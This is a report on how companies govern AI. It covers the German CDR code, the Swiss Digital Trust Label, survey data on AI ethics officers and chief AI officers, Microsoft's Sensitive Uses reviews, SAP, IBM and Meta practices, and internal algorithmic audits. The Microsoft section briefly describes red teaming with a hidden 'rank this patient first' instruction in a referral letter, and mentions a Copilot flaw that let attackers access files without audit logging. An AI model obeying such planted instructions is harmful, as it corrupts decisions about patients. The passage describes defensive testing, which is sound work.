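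Atruvia expects the solar installation to supply 13% of the electricity that two of its buildings use, but CDR Initiative's *First CDR-Report published by our member Atruvia* (2025), a summary from the following day, gives a figure of about 10%. Little depends on the difference, and different measuring dates may explain it, but an outside auditor would have asked Atruvia about it.

### The CDR Manifesto and the Digital Trust Label

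The International CDR Manifesto is less binding than the German code. Wiseway's *UN Digital Compact* describes it as seven principles from an international group of academics and corporate practitioners. According to the abstract of a white paper from IEEE, the engineering association, one reason for producing it was that few organisations have the skills, knowledge or resources for a coherent policy on responsibilities that may conflict. A company without such a policy could use the Manifesto to plan one.

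The Manifesto's definition, as the web design agency Mightybytes quotes it, covers practices that help an organisation use data and technology "in ways that are perceived as socially, economically, and environmentally responsible". The words "perceived as" weaken the definition considerably, because people might still perceive a company as responsible if its hiring tool rejected qualified women and nobody outside noticed. The German code commits its members to actually behave responsibly, though nobody verifies that they do.

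Switzerland's Digital Trust Label includes the outside check that the code and the Manifesto lack. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, launched it in January 2022 with 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users. The label applies to a particular digital service, such as an app, which independent auditors assess against the criteria. A service that fails does not receive the label, so the company has a reason to correct the faults auditors find that it would not have if it wrote its own report.

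Companies decide whether to apply for a label and which service to submit. A supermarket chain might earn a label for its shopping app and never submit the tool that screens its job applicants. The label would be good evidence about the app, but customers might take it as a judgement on the whole company. An audit against fixed criteria can also miss harms that nobody foresaw when the criteria were written.

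### Assessment by investors and benchmarks

Investors have begun to set out what they expect from companies on digital responsibility. The Ethos Foundation, a Swiss group that promotes socially responsible investment, wants companies to adopt a comprehensive CDR strategy. Its first principle is to establish a digital responsibility code. The asset manager Federated Hermes (2025) published principles on digital governance three years after an earlier set on digital rights. It lists several developments since then, including the release of ChatGPT and its rivals, and the spread of AI from early adopters such as technology and finance into every sector. Investors who share that view have reason to question retailers and builders, as well as software firms, about AI.

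Investors usually start with what a company publishes and can then question its managers. If the answers are poor, they can vote against directors or sell their shares. These sanctions are stronger than anything in the German code, but investors will mostly use them when they expect a problem to cost the company money. The CDR calculus of Wirtz and colleagues shows that harm to customers does not always cost the company money.

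The World Benchmarking Alliance compares companies using public evidence, and has found that far more of them publish AI principles than show evidence of applying them. Such comparisons put pressure on the lowest-ranked companies and show which practices are rare across an industry. They also favour companies that are good at documentation, since a company can get credit for a well-written policy before anybody has followed it, but not for careful testing that it never publishes.

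An investor could fill some of these gaps by asking a company like Atruvia which groups its bias tests compare and what the tests found. The company might answer in confidence, and the investor would then know more about the models than the bank customers whose data the models process know.

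## AI ethics leaders: titles, duties and appointment

Some companies have an AI ethics leader, a senior employee whose main task is the ethics or responsible use of the company's AI. In others, a lawyer, privacy specialist or head of IT has taken on this work alongside another job. Many companies have not clearly assigned it to anyone.

Job titles are a poor guide to what AI ethics leaders do. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), who surveyed 351 organisations for *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, point out that organisations with identical titles can differ in their capacity to govern AI. It is more useful to know what a leader should achieve, whom they report to, what they have the authority to stop and what budget they have.

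### Six roles compared

A chief AI officer's main job is usually to get the company to use AI. *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), from the technology company IBM's research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value, surveyed 624 chief AI officers and their equivalents. They said their companies had created the post mainly to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption. Of those surveyed, 57% reported to the chief executive or the board, and 61% controlled the company's AI budget. Compliance with AI ethics and governance was among their harder tasks, but they gave it low priority.

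A later study, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), recommends that the chief AI officer control "funding gates", the points at which a project must get more money to continue. This would let the officer stop projects, but the officer would probably use the power mostly on unprofitable ones.

A chief responsible AI officer aims to keep the company's AI safe, fair and lawful, typically by running a company-wide programme of rules, training and checks. An AI ethics officer often has the narrower job of advising on contested uses, though the two titles can mean the same thing. At Boston Consulting Group, the chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the responsible AI policy and the process for managing AI risks, according to a case study in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The report comes from the IAPP, a professional association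 with its roots in privacy work.

An AI governance lead, or responsible AI lead, does much of the daily work, including keeping the list of the company's AI systems, making sure teams complete impact assessments, and following changes in the law. A CDR manager, such as BARMER's CDR coordinator, covers more subjects, from accessibility to energy use, and may spend little time on AI.

An AI ethics board's power depends on the rules that set it up. IBM's board makes decisions about the company's AI ethics policies and practices. The recruitment company Randstad has a steering committee for key decisions about AI and a separate advisory board for ethical issues. Only 3% of the IAPP's respondents worked for an organisation with an external advisory council that discusses AI.

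The table shows the usual pattern for each role, though companies use the titles loosely and many will not fit it.

| Role | Main aim | Usually reports to | May usually stop | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | AI strategy and adoption | Chief executive or board | Funding for weak projects | Often the company's whole AI budget |
| Chief responsible AI officer | Safe, fair and lawful AI | Chief executive or head of legal | A release, if company rules allow a veto | A programme budget |
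| AI ethics officer | Advice on contested uses | Legal, compliance or risk executive | Little alone, but can refer a case upwards | Small |
| AI governance lead | Rules, records and assessments | Head of legal, IT or risk | A project with missing assessments | Small, often part of a department's |
| CDR manager | Wider digital commitments | Digital or sustainability executive | Little | Shared with other CDR work |
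| AI ethics board | Decisions or advice on contested uses | Senior management | Depends on its rules | Rarely its own |

Suppose a supermarket chain's new CV-screening tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The chief AI officer, whose targets concern adoption, may focus on the hours the tool saves store managers. The AI governance lead may notice that nobody tested it for bias, and the AI ethics officer may argue that the chain should switch it off until somebody does. The stores will probably keep using it unless the governance lead or the ethics officer has a veto or can persuade somebody who does.

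### Authority, reporting lines and money

Few organisations give their AI governance roles a veto. Frimpong and Botchey asked organisations how much authority their highest such role had, and 285 gave a usable answer. In 58 (20%), the holder could approve or veto AI systems. In 113 (40%), the role was advisory but influential, in 56 it was limited to documentation and compliance, and in 39 the respondent called it symbolic. Respondents at the other 19 were unsure.

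Even the 20% figure may be unreliable. The survey's breakdown implies that about 137 of the 351 organisations had no formal AI governance role and 214 did. Since 285 described the authority of their highest role, at least 71 must have been describing an informal arrangement. The respondents were also senior managers describing their own organisations, and they may overstate how much power they have given to a critic.

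Most of the roles are below top management. Only 22 of 284 organisations placed their highest AI governance role among the top executives, while 95 gave it to a vice president or director. The role most often reported to a chief risk officer, followed by heads of information or technology. In 56 of 282 organisations it reported to the chief executive or the board, a much smaller share than among IBM's chief AI officers. Another 79 respondents did not know whom the role reported to, although Frimpong and Botchey had chosen people who should know how their organisation governs AI. This is a bad sign, because an ethics officer will find it hard to escalate a dispute if senior colleagues don't know whom the officer reports to.

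In the IAPP's survey of more than 670 people, the most senior AI governance employee most often reported to the head of legal (23%), the chief executive (17%) or the chief information officer (14%). The reporting line can affect which objections get attention. A head of legal will probably listen to a warning about a lawsuit, but may care less about a practice that is lawful but unfair. A chief information officer may be responsible for delivering the system that the objection is about.

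Of the IAPP's respondents, 64% also considered their AI governance budget too small, while 18% considered it sufficient. Where the privacy department led the work, 66% had less than $100,000, which might not pay for one experienced specialist. Organisations with budgets above $5 million were the only group in which a majority thought they had enough. People who run a programme have a reason to want more money for it, but a budget under $100,000 would make it difficult to test many systems thoroughly.

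### How companies fill the posts

Companies often add AI ethics to an existing job. Isabella Grandi of the IT services company NTT Data told Computer Weekly that this is still the case in most places, often in data governance or legal, and that a separate ethics officer isn't feasible for smaller businesses. The IAPP similarly reported that privacy departments had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance departments in another 22%, and IT in 17%. Only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional.

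Privacy staff are a natural choice to lead AI ethics work because they already assess risks to individuals and can add questions about AI to the forms they use. At IBM, the Chief Privacy Office took on responsible AI and later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. But the skills overlap only partly. A privacy lawyer can judge whether a supermarket may lawfully use an AI tool to process an applicant's CV, but will usually need a data scientist to find out whether the tool makes more mistakes about women.

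At Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that more advanced AI might create legal problems, and brought in the IT department. The two departments wrote the company's first AI principles in 2019. After the chief technology officer left, the work gradually moved from IT towards privacy and compliance. Randstad has no independent AI governance department, but it has freed some employees for the work and hired others with particular skills.

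The IAPP concludes that privacy departments and ethics and compliance departments are probably better leaders of AI governance than IT. The share of respondents confident of complying with the EU AI Act was 67% where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. This is weak evidence, because the survey measured confidence rather than compliance, and the IAPP, as an association of privacy professionals, has an interest in the result. Organisations that left AI governance to IT were also less likely to use AI, so some may have had less reason to prepare.

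The survey dates from spring 2024, so its data are also old. The IAPP still had the 2025 edition of the report on its website in August 2026.

Companies most often fill the post of chief AI officer by promoting from within. In IBM's 2025 survey, 57% of the officers came from inside the organisation, and 73% had worked on data at some point. IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* reports that Schneider Electric, a French energy technology company, created the post in 2021 and promoted Philippe Rambach from within to consolidate AI work already under way. The company's central team sets strategy and standards and provides tools, while the business units put AI to use.

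Rambach is responsible for AI adoption and for the standards and guardrails that limit it. Someone in that position can build safeguards into a project from the start and has the budget to pay for them. The danger is that the same person judges a project's benefits and its risks, and the company will notice a late launch sooner than an unfair decision. IBM's article praises the speed and consistency of Schneider's approach but mentions no case in which the company gave up a profitable use of AI on ethical grounds.

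The brewer Heineken hired Surajeet Ghosh from outside because it wanted to build its AI capabilities almost from scratch. Soon after starting, Ghosh helped to analyse the returns on Instagram advertising for two of its beers, and IBM reports that sales improved by 30% as a result. This work, which concerned sales rather than ethics, is a good example of what the title involves.

Outsiders bring new skills and have no old projects to defend, which could be particularly useful in an ethics post. But they lack the contacts to learn about a doubtful project early. Tim Crawford of the research firm AVOA, who advises chief information officers, compares chief AI officers with the chief digital officers of a decade ago. Companies rushed to hire digital officers from outside, and some of these hires struggled because they did not know the business well enough.

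### How many organisations have these roles

The regional figures in Frimpong and Botchey's survey add up to the following totals. One organisation can appear in several rows.

| Role | Organisations (of 351) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI lead | 99 | 28% |
| AI governance committee or ethics board | 93 | 26% |
| AI risk or compliance officer | 45 | 13% |
| Chief AI officer | 39 | 11% |
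| AI ethics officer | 23 | 7% |
| Algorithmic auditor | 8 | 2% |

Responsible AI leads were most common in North America, where 41% of organisations had one. Organisations in the Asia-Pacific region preferred committees (39%) and had the largest share of chief AI officers (18%). None of the 32 African organisations had a chief AI officer.

About 39% of the whole sample had none of these roles, although 73% already used AI and another 14% planned to within 18 months. The share without such roles may be higher among organisations in general. Frimpong and Botchey built their list by looking for signs that an organisation used AI or cared about governing it, including job adverts for AI governance posts, and invited recipients to pass the survey on. That method suited an initial study of the subject, but it favours organisations that have these roles.

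Frimpong and Botchey also sorted the organisations into four groups by statistical similarity. They chose four partly because the groups were easy to interpret, so the boundaries are rough. Only 79 organisations (23%) were in the group they call "institutionalised", which had more authority, resources and formal roles. The largest group, with 113 organisations, governed AI inside operational departments without strong support from the top. Another 87 had little authority or money for the work, and 72 had no formal roles.

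IBM's figure for chief AI officers is much higher. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders between February and April 2026, and 76% of their organisations had a chief AI officer. IBM's figure for 2025 was 26%, which would mean the share almost tripled in a year.

The two samples are not comparable. The 26% is the share of organisations with a chief AI officer among more than 2,300 that IBM contacted for its 2025 survey of those officers. It chose them to cover particular regions and types of organisation. The 2026 sample consists of large organisations, with a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion, and nearly four in five are listed on a stock exchange. IBM does not describe the size of the organisations it contacted in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from a different mix of companies. An earlier figure of 11%, for 2023, comes from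 a magazine article.

The post of chief AI officer is probably becoming more common. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) notes that the bank HSBC named its first in March 2026 and Deloitte UK in June. But the size of the increase depends on who counts as a chief AI officer. IBM has nobody with that title, though colleagues describe Joanne Wright, its senior vice president of transformation and operations, as the equivalent. When asked whether she holds the role in practice, she answered "Yes and no." Chief executives of other companies with a similar arrangement could reasonably answer either yes or no if a survey asked whether they have a chief AI officer.

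Organisation size explains at least part of the gap between IBM's 76% and the 11% in Frimpong and Botchey's survey, where about 45% of organisations had fewer than 250 employees and only 6% had 10,000 or more. BSI, citing a survey by the research firm Foundry, reports that 34% of large enterprises have governance programmes, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. Older organisations are also more likely to have a person or team in charge of AI compliance (63% of those established for more than ten years, compared with 41% of those under five years old).

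A small firm can be careful without an AI ethics officer. In a ten-person business that uses one chatbot, the owner can decide what staff may paste into it. It is more worrying when a supermarket chain has nobody responsible for AI ethics, because a hiring tool can reject thousands of applicants before anyone at head office looks at the results.

IBM's 76% shows that large companies want somebody to lead their adoption of AI, but it is of little use for the main question of whether governance changes products. The 7% with an AI ethics officer and the 28% with a responsible AI lead are more relevant, though many of those people can only advise.

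### Do companies with a chief AI officer earn more?

IBM's 2025 study reported that organisations with a chief AI officer earned a 10% greater return on their AI spending, and its 2026 study put the advantage at 5%. Both figures are correlations. The officer may not be the cause, since a company that already earns good returns from AI has the money and a reason to create the post. IBM's researchers describe the 2026 findings as associations rather than causal relationships.

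The comparison in the 2025 study is also hard to check, because its description of methods covers a sample of chief AI officers and their equivalents but does not explain where the figures for organisations without one came from. Officers also have an interest in reporting that their own programmes are successful.

IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it benefits when companies expand their use of AI and appoint someone to buy it. Its 2026 article on the role recommends "orchestration-led governance" and ends with links to a product called watsonx Orchestrate. IBM's partner in the 2025 study, the Dubai Future Foundation, also has an interest, because one of its initiatives oversees the selection of chief AI officers across Dubai's government. The foundation's *AI in Motion* (2026), a joint report with IBM, links coordinated AI governance to a 20% higher return, a finding that warrants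 caution because of these interests.

Even if the officer raises returns, the figure does not measure ethics, because a hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women can still save the supermarket money.

### One officer or a shared duty

The main argument for a single AI ethics officer is that somebody must be accountable when things go wrong. BSI warns that companies often split AI strategy, risk and oversight across several roles, which makes it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If a rejected applicant complained about the supermarket's CV tool, the personnel department might blame IT for installing it, and IT might blame the lawyers for approving the contract. A named officer could not pass the complaint on so easily. Employees worried about a project would also know whom to tell.

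Some evidence suggests that companies lack this clarity. In the IAPP's survey, 44% of respondents said that the absence of a clear mandate made it harder to report on AI governance. Respondents whose organisation had an AI governance committee were less likely to have this problem, but this may be because well-organised companies are more likely to set up a committee.

The argument against a single officer is that everyone else may stop feeling responsible. An engineer who notices that the training data contain few women might assume the ethics officer will deal with it, but the officer may have only a few colleagues and no time to look at every dataset. Lula Mohanty, a managing partner at IBM Consulting, says "No one person should own AI", and Wright says each leader at IBM is accountable for adoption in their own team. Both are talking mainly about adoption, but the point applies at least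 as strongly to ethics, because the people who build a system make many of the choices that determine whether it is fair.

None of these sources measures whether appointing an officer makes other employees less careful. This risk is plausible, and it probably depends on which duties the company tells its engineers and managers they still have.

A single officer can also get the blame for other people's decisions, especially if the officer can only advise. If the supermarket ignored the officer's warning about the CV tool and a newspaper later reported the bias, the company could dismiss the officer and keep the managers who made the decision.

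Several companies in the IAPP's case studies combine central leadership with wider responsibility:

- At Mastercard, the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer jointly chair the council that reviews potentially high-risk uses of AI. Neither caution nor adoption has the chair to itself.
- The Canadian telecoms company TELUS has a central Data & Trust Office, and executives in each part of the business appoint "data stewards" who help colleagues with impact assessments.
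- At BCG, the executive sponsors of a project can follow its risks, and what the team is doing about them, in the same software as the specialists.

These are the companies' own favourable descriptions, and the case studies do not compare results before and after. They do show that a company can have a central authority on AI ethics while others in the company stay involved in the subject.

Companies can also change the arrangement over time. The University of Technology Sydney's *Designing AI governance structures* advises many organisations, especially large ones, to begin with central decision-making and later make AI governance part of ordinary management. This makes sense where few employees know enough to judge an AI system. But a company might dissolve the central team to save money before anyone else has learned to do its work.

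BSI found little evidence that any one model of ownership consistently outperforms the others, so the choice has to rest on argument. The best arrangement seems to be two named people with different duties. IBM suggests something similar for chief AI officers, who would set standards while the managers of each business line remain accountable for results. In the supermarket chain, the head of recruitment would be accountable for how the CV tool treats applicants and would have to order the bias test. The AI ethics officer would decide what the test must cover, and could suspend the tool if the head of recruitment had not run the test.

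## How companies review AI products before release

A pre-release review is a check that an AI product must pass, or is meant to pass, before customers can use it. An AI ethics leader's authority matters most at this point, because the product is nearly finished and managers want to meet its launch date. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's reviews in enough detail to follow a product through them. Microsoft wrote the report partly to win customers' trust, so it's better evidence of what the reviews involve than of their effectiveness.

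### Microsoft's rules and the people who apply them

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an internal rulebook for AI that the company first wrote in 2019 and recently rebuilt. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers AI applications that it obtains from other firms and deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application. Others apply only in particular situations, such as when a product is an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, or a chatbot that users might become emotionally attached to.

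A Responsible AI Council sits at the top of the programme and meets every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business, including engineering and sales. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes them as accountable for whether their groups follow the rules. Below them, division leads put new policies into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the Standard day to day.

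Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI develops policy and runs the reviews of the most sensitive products. The company also has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. Its responsible AI leaders regularly update a board committee on the programme's progress, but Microsoft does not say that the committee approves individual products.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so he is responsible for both AI products and their safeguards. Philippe Rambach has a similar dual role at Schneider Electric, with the same advantages and dangers.

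### A patient-ranking tool under review

Microsoft requires special review for some uses of AI, such as systems that "prioritize access to healthcare services". A hypothetical example is a Microsoft tool that reads doctors' referral letters and ranks patients for a hospital's specialist appointments.

The team starts by answering a few factual questions. Software uses the answers to sort the product by risk and show the team which requirements apply. Microsoft does not list the questions, but they might cover whether the tool processes health records or whether its output affects individuals. Factual questions suit people who aren't ethics specialists, because an engineer can easily say whether the tool reads medical letters but might not know whether that makes it "high-risk".

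This routing depends on teams answering honestly and completely. A team that described its product as appointment scheduling might receive only the requirements for a calendar. Microsoft has added quality controls to check that assessments fit the product, but does not report how often it finds a mistake.

Microsoft bans some uses entirely. The company says that in 2025 it added the practices prohibited by the EU AI Act to its list of "restricted uses". One of these is social scoring, which broadly means rating people on their social behaviour and treating them worse as a result. If the patient tool moved people down the list for unpaid rent, it could count as social scoring.

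A ranking based on medical need is not a restricted use, but it does need a Sensitive Uses review. A product needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. The tool meets this criterion because it influences who sees a specialist first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. A patient with early cancer might wait months if the tool ranked them too low.
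- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights. This might apply if the tool consistently ranked one ethnic group below equally ill patients from other groups.

Including misuse widens the review. For example, a hospital might use a patient ranking to turn away everyone in the bottom fifth, even though the developers meant it only to decide the order of appointments.

Next, the team gets guidance from specialists in the Office of Responsible AI. In 2025 the Sensitive Uses team included people with backgrounds in engineering, law, social science and cybersecurity, and could consult a wider panel with expertise in human rights and privacy. Microsoft says its reviews set requirements for the specific product, which often go beyond the Standard.

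Smart Impression, for example, drafts the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings. The main danger was that a draft might not match those findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made sure that no draft could enter a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed it and signed it off.

Reviewers could similarly require a doctor to approve the patient tool's rankings, but this safeguard would probably be weaker than in radiology. A radiologist can compare a short summary with findings they have just made, while a doctor with a list of 200 patients can't reread every letter. So the reviewers might also ask the team to compare how the tool ranks equally ill patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

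Testing includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says product teams generally do their own red teaming, but an independent AI Red Team tests models and products that Microsoft has designated high-risk. For the patient tool, testers might hide the instruction "rank this patient first" in a referral letter to see whether the tool follows it.

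The tool would also need medical testing. Microsoft had more than 250 licensed clinicians and some members of the public evaluate Copilot Health, which answers users' health questions and can draw on their medical records. Users may leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when they ask about calf pain, so the team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. Referral letters can also leave out important details, but a tool that reads them can't question the patient.

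Before release, assessors examine the test results and safeguards. Microsoft does not explain who has the final say if the assessors still object and the product team wants to go ahead. It is firmer about its most capable AI models, promising to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. That promise is part of a framework for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and would not cover the patient tool.

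Microsoft often releases a product in stages. In May 2026, it offered Copilot Health first to selected adults in the US. The patient-ranking tool could start in one hospital, where staff would still rank patients themselves and compare the results.

After release, Microsoft monitors products through system logs, user feedback and reports from outsiders. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, external researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to access files without being recorded in the usual audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault.

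Outside researchers can find security faults and have somewhere to report them, but a patient who waits too long for an appointment may not know that software ranked them. Monitoring the patient tool would therefore work only if someone regularly checked what happened to the people near the bottom of its list.

### The number of reviews and their results

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review. Over the same period, the company's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Microsoft does not explain how far the two groups overlap, so adding them together could count some products twice.

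More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or other AI that acts with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom products, and about a fifth of those, roughly 30 in a year, were in healthcare and life sciences. The reviewers should therefore have some experience with tools like the one that ranks patients.

The number of generative AI cases submitted for review at Microsoft has grown quickly, from just over 1,300 in 2024. This could mean that the company reviews a larger share of its products, or that it makes more of them. The simpler questionnaire may also have encouraged teams to submit cases.

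Microsoft does not report how many cases its reviewers changed, delayed or refused. A company that approved all 450 of its sensitive products unchanged could report the same number of reviews as one that redesigned 150 and refused 20. The figures therefore show that Microsoft's teams use the review process on a large scale, but not whether it affects what the company releases. Microsoft also does not give the number of reviewers or the time they spend on a case, which would at least indicate how thorough they can be.

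The case studies are better evidence. Smart Impression is the clearest, because Microsoft links the safeguards directly to requirements from the Sensitive Uses team. Two other products changed after testing:

- MAI-Image-1, an image generator, sometimes added children to pictures when the user hadn't asked for them, for example in a scene of people on a trampoline. The team made its safety filter stricter, and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.
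- Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can process speech, guessed sensitive attributes such as a speaker's country of origin in 27% of tests. An instruction not to do so reduced this to 0.4%. However, developers can download the model and run it without the instruction.

These changes reduced risks before release. The stricter image filter also made the product slightly less useful, which is some evidence that Microsoft will give up some usefulness for safety. But a careful product team might have made the changes to the image generator and the speech model without any company-wide review. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, and every case study in its 2026 report is about a product it released.

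A company could publish the results of its reviews without revealing trade secrets. It would only need to report how many products its reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions, sent back for more work, and refused. Readers would still have to interpret these figures with care, because a low number of refusals could mean that reviewers are weak or that teams have learned not to submit bad ideas.

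### Committees at SAP and IBM

SAP, a German business software company, gives committees a larger role. In 2018 it set up an internal steering committee of senior managers and an external advisory panel of academics and other experts. Its 2022 Global AI Ethics Policy bans some uses of AI and requires teams to take high-risk uses to the steering committee. The external panel advises SAP on its general approach but does not approve individual products.

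IBM relies more on people inside its business units. According to the company's own account of its AI ethics board, each unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who look for problems in their colleagues' projects. They handle simpler cases themselves and refer harder ones to the board. A committee of senior executives oversees the board.

All three companies would probably notice a tool that ranks patients, but in different ways. At Microsoft, the team's questionnaire answers should lead to a Sensitive Uses review. At SAP, somebody has to classify the tool as high-risk before the steering committee sees it. At IBM, a focal point might hear about it at an early meeting, before anyone fills in a form. Focal points know their unit's work, but they may find it awkward to delay a project that their manager wants.

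SAP's outside experts have no career at the company to protect, so they can criticise it more freely. However, they can't object to a product they never see. A company that wanted more independent reviews could let a panel of outside experts examine a few difficult cases each year, including some that the internal committee had already approved.

A committee of senior managers could discuss a few dozen products a year in depth, but not Microsoft's 2,500. Any large company therefore needs a way to decide which products people will examine closely.

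### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, the US public radio network NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, aimed to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. These covered new features and updates, including those that use AI. Until then, human reviewers had checked for risks such as invasions of privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or abusive content, and product teams had needed their approval before a launch.

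In the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision identifying the risks and setting requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk.

In its defence, Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, which it audited, and would still rely on human experts for new or complex problems. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

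Critics, some of them former Meta employees, objected that the company would launch more products with less scrutiny and discover harm only after it had reached users. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. They may not recognise a risk when they fill in the form, and if they do, they have a reason to play it down.

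Meta has a reasonable argument for automating simple cases. If reviewers spend time approving new button colours, they have less time to examine a feature that recommends strangers to teenagers. Software also applies rules consistently, while tired reviewers may not.

Microsoft also uses a questionnaire and automatic routing, but its software selects the requirements, and experts still give guidance on the cases that teams submit. At Meta, the software would make most of the decisions. The objection is therefore strongest where a wrong answer on the form means that nobody reviews the product. Meta could test this by having experts review a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the software's decision, and publishing how often they disagreed.

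### Rejecting an idea before anyone builds it

These reviews usually cover products that a team has already decided to make, although objections are easiest to act on at the idea stage. Ethics staff often complain that colleagues consult them too late, and audits of finished systems come even later.

In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether product teams could consider ethics when choosing between ideas. They recruited 15 people in the US, including designers, data scientists and business strategists, who each had at least two years' experience developing new AI products. The invitations did not mention ethics. The researchers divided the participants into four teams, and each team played the employees of an imaginary education company in a 90-minute online workshop.

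The teams considered six ideas that the researchers had prepared. Working alone, participants first rated each idea using 15 questions about whether people would want it and whether the company could build and afford it. The researchers put questions about harm and bias among the commercial ones. Each team then discussed the ideas and placed them on a chart of risks and benefits.

All four teams put the same two ideas in the high-risk, low-benefit corner of the chart. One would evaluate teachers, partly through classroom cameras, to help school districts decide whom to dismiss. The other would monitor pupils' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams were more positive about an AI careers adviser and a programming assistant for students.

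Participants thought the teacher system could be fairly valuable to school administrators, the customers, but they rejected it because of the risk to teachers, who would neither buy nor use it. Jung and colleagues conclude that teams turned down some ideas primarily for ethical reasons. But participants also expected the teacher system to cost too much and perform badly, and they doubted that software could reliably recognise cheating when nervous students behave so differently.

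The teams often tried to improve an idea instead of rejecting it. One participant suggested that an essay-marking system could show teachers example essays for comparison and leave the marking to them.

The study is small, and its design made it easier to reject ideas. The participants hadn't thought of the ideas themselves, had no money or promotion at stake, and didn't have to work with their teammates afterwards. The researchers deliberately included some risky ideas, drawing partly on a database of real AI incidents. They also asked questions that drew attention to harm, and no comparison group chose without those questions. The results show that practitioners can recognise and reject a harmful idea when they have time and a suitable method, but not how often they would do so at work.

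Most participants said they had no part in choosing new products at their companies. Those who did said board members and investors overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky projects that followed market trends. If that is common, training product teams to spot bad ideas will have little effect unless the executives who choose the products use the same method. Before funding the patient-ranking tool, for example, those executives would have to ask whether a hospital should let software rank its patients.

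## How companies audit their AI systems

In an internal audit, employees who did not build an AI system examine it against stated criteria. They look at how the team made its decisions as well as what the system does, and they can recommend that the company abandon the system. Frimpong and Botchey found in a survey that few companies employ specialist algorithmic auditors.

Companies use the word "audit" loosely. The table shows how internal audit usually differs from the checks that people confuse it with.

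| Check | Who does it | Criteria | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product testing | Usually the team that built the system | Technical targets, such as accuracy | The team and its managers |
| Pre-release review | Reviewers who can set conditions for a launch, as at Microsoft | Company rules for that type of product | The team and whoever approves the launch |
| Internal audit | Employees who did not build the system | The company's principles and policies, a standard or the law | Senior managers and the board, rarely the public |
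| External audit | People outside the company | The law, a standard or the auditors' own questions | The client, a regulator or the public |

The product team at the maker of the CV-screening tool tests it by comparing men's and women's shortlisting rates. The reviewers check the result before approving the tool for sale. Months later, an internal auditor might ask whether the team ran the comparison for every update, who decided how large a gap would stop a release, and whether a manager ever waived the rule.

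*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains why a company might want its own auditors. Outsiders can often see only a system's outputs, because companies protect their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Outsiders also tend to examine a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. Employees can see more and start earlier, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Outsiders have made some of the most important discoveries. For example, an external audit of facial analysis systems found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

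### The five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose a five-stage audit called SMACTR, after the initials of its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents that together form the audit report. Auditors judge the system against the company's own AI principles. Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in contrast to the usual pace of AI development.

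They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. The other wants software that recognises smiles, so that its photo booths can take a picture at the right moment.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and who it could affect, and look at similar systems elsewhere. They do little work on the software itself at this point. The product team supplies its project proposal and a statement of the principles it is meant to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which lists possible harms and how severe they would be in that setting. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

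During mapping, the auditors list the people who worked on the system, draw up an overview of its parts and interview the staff. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which people work through a design asking how each part could fail and what would follow. In the child abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child to be injured or killed. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and the interviews should bring out who chose between them and why. The risks of the smile detector are less obvious, but it could fail people with autism or people from cultures where people keep a straight face in formal photographs.

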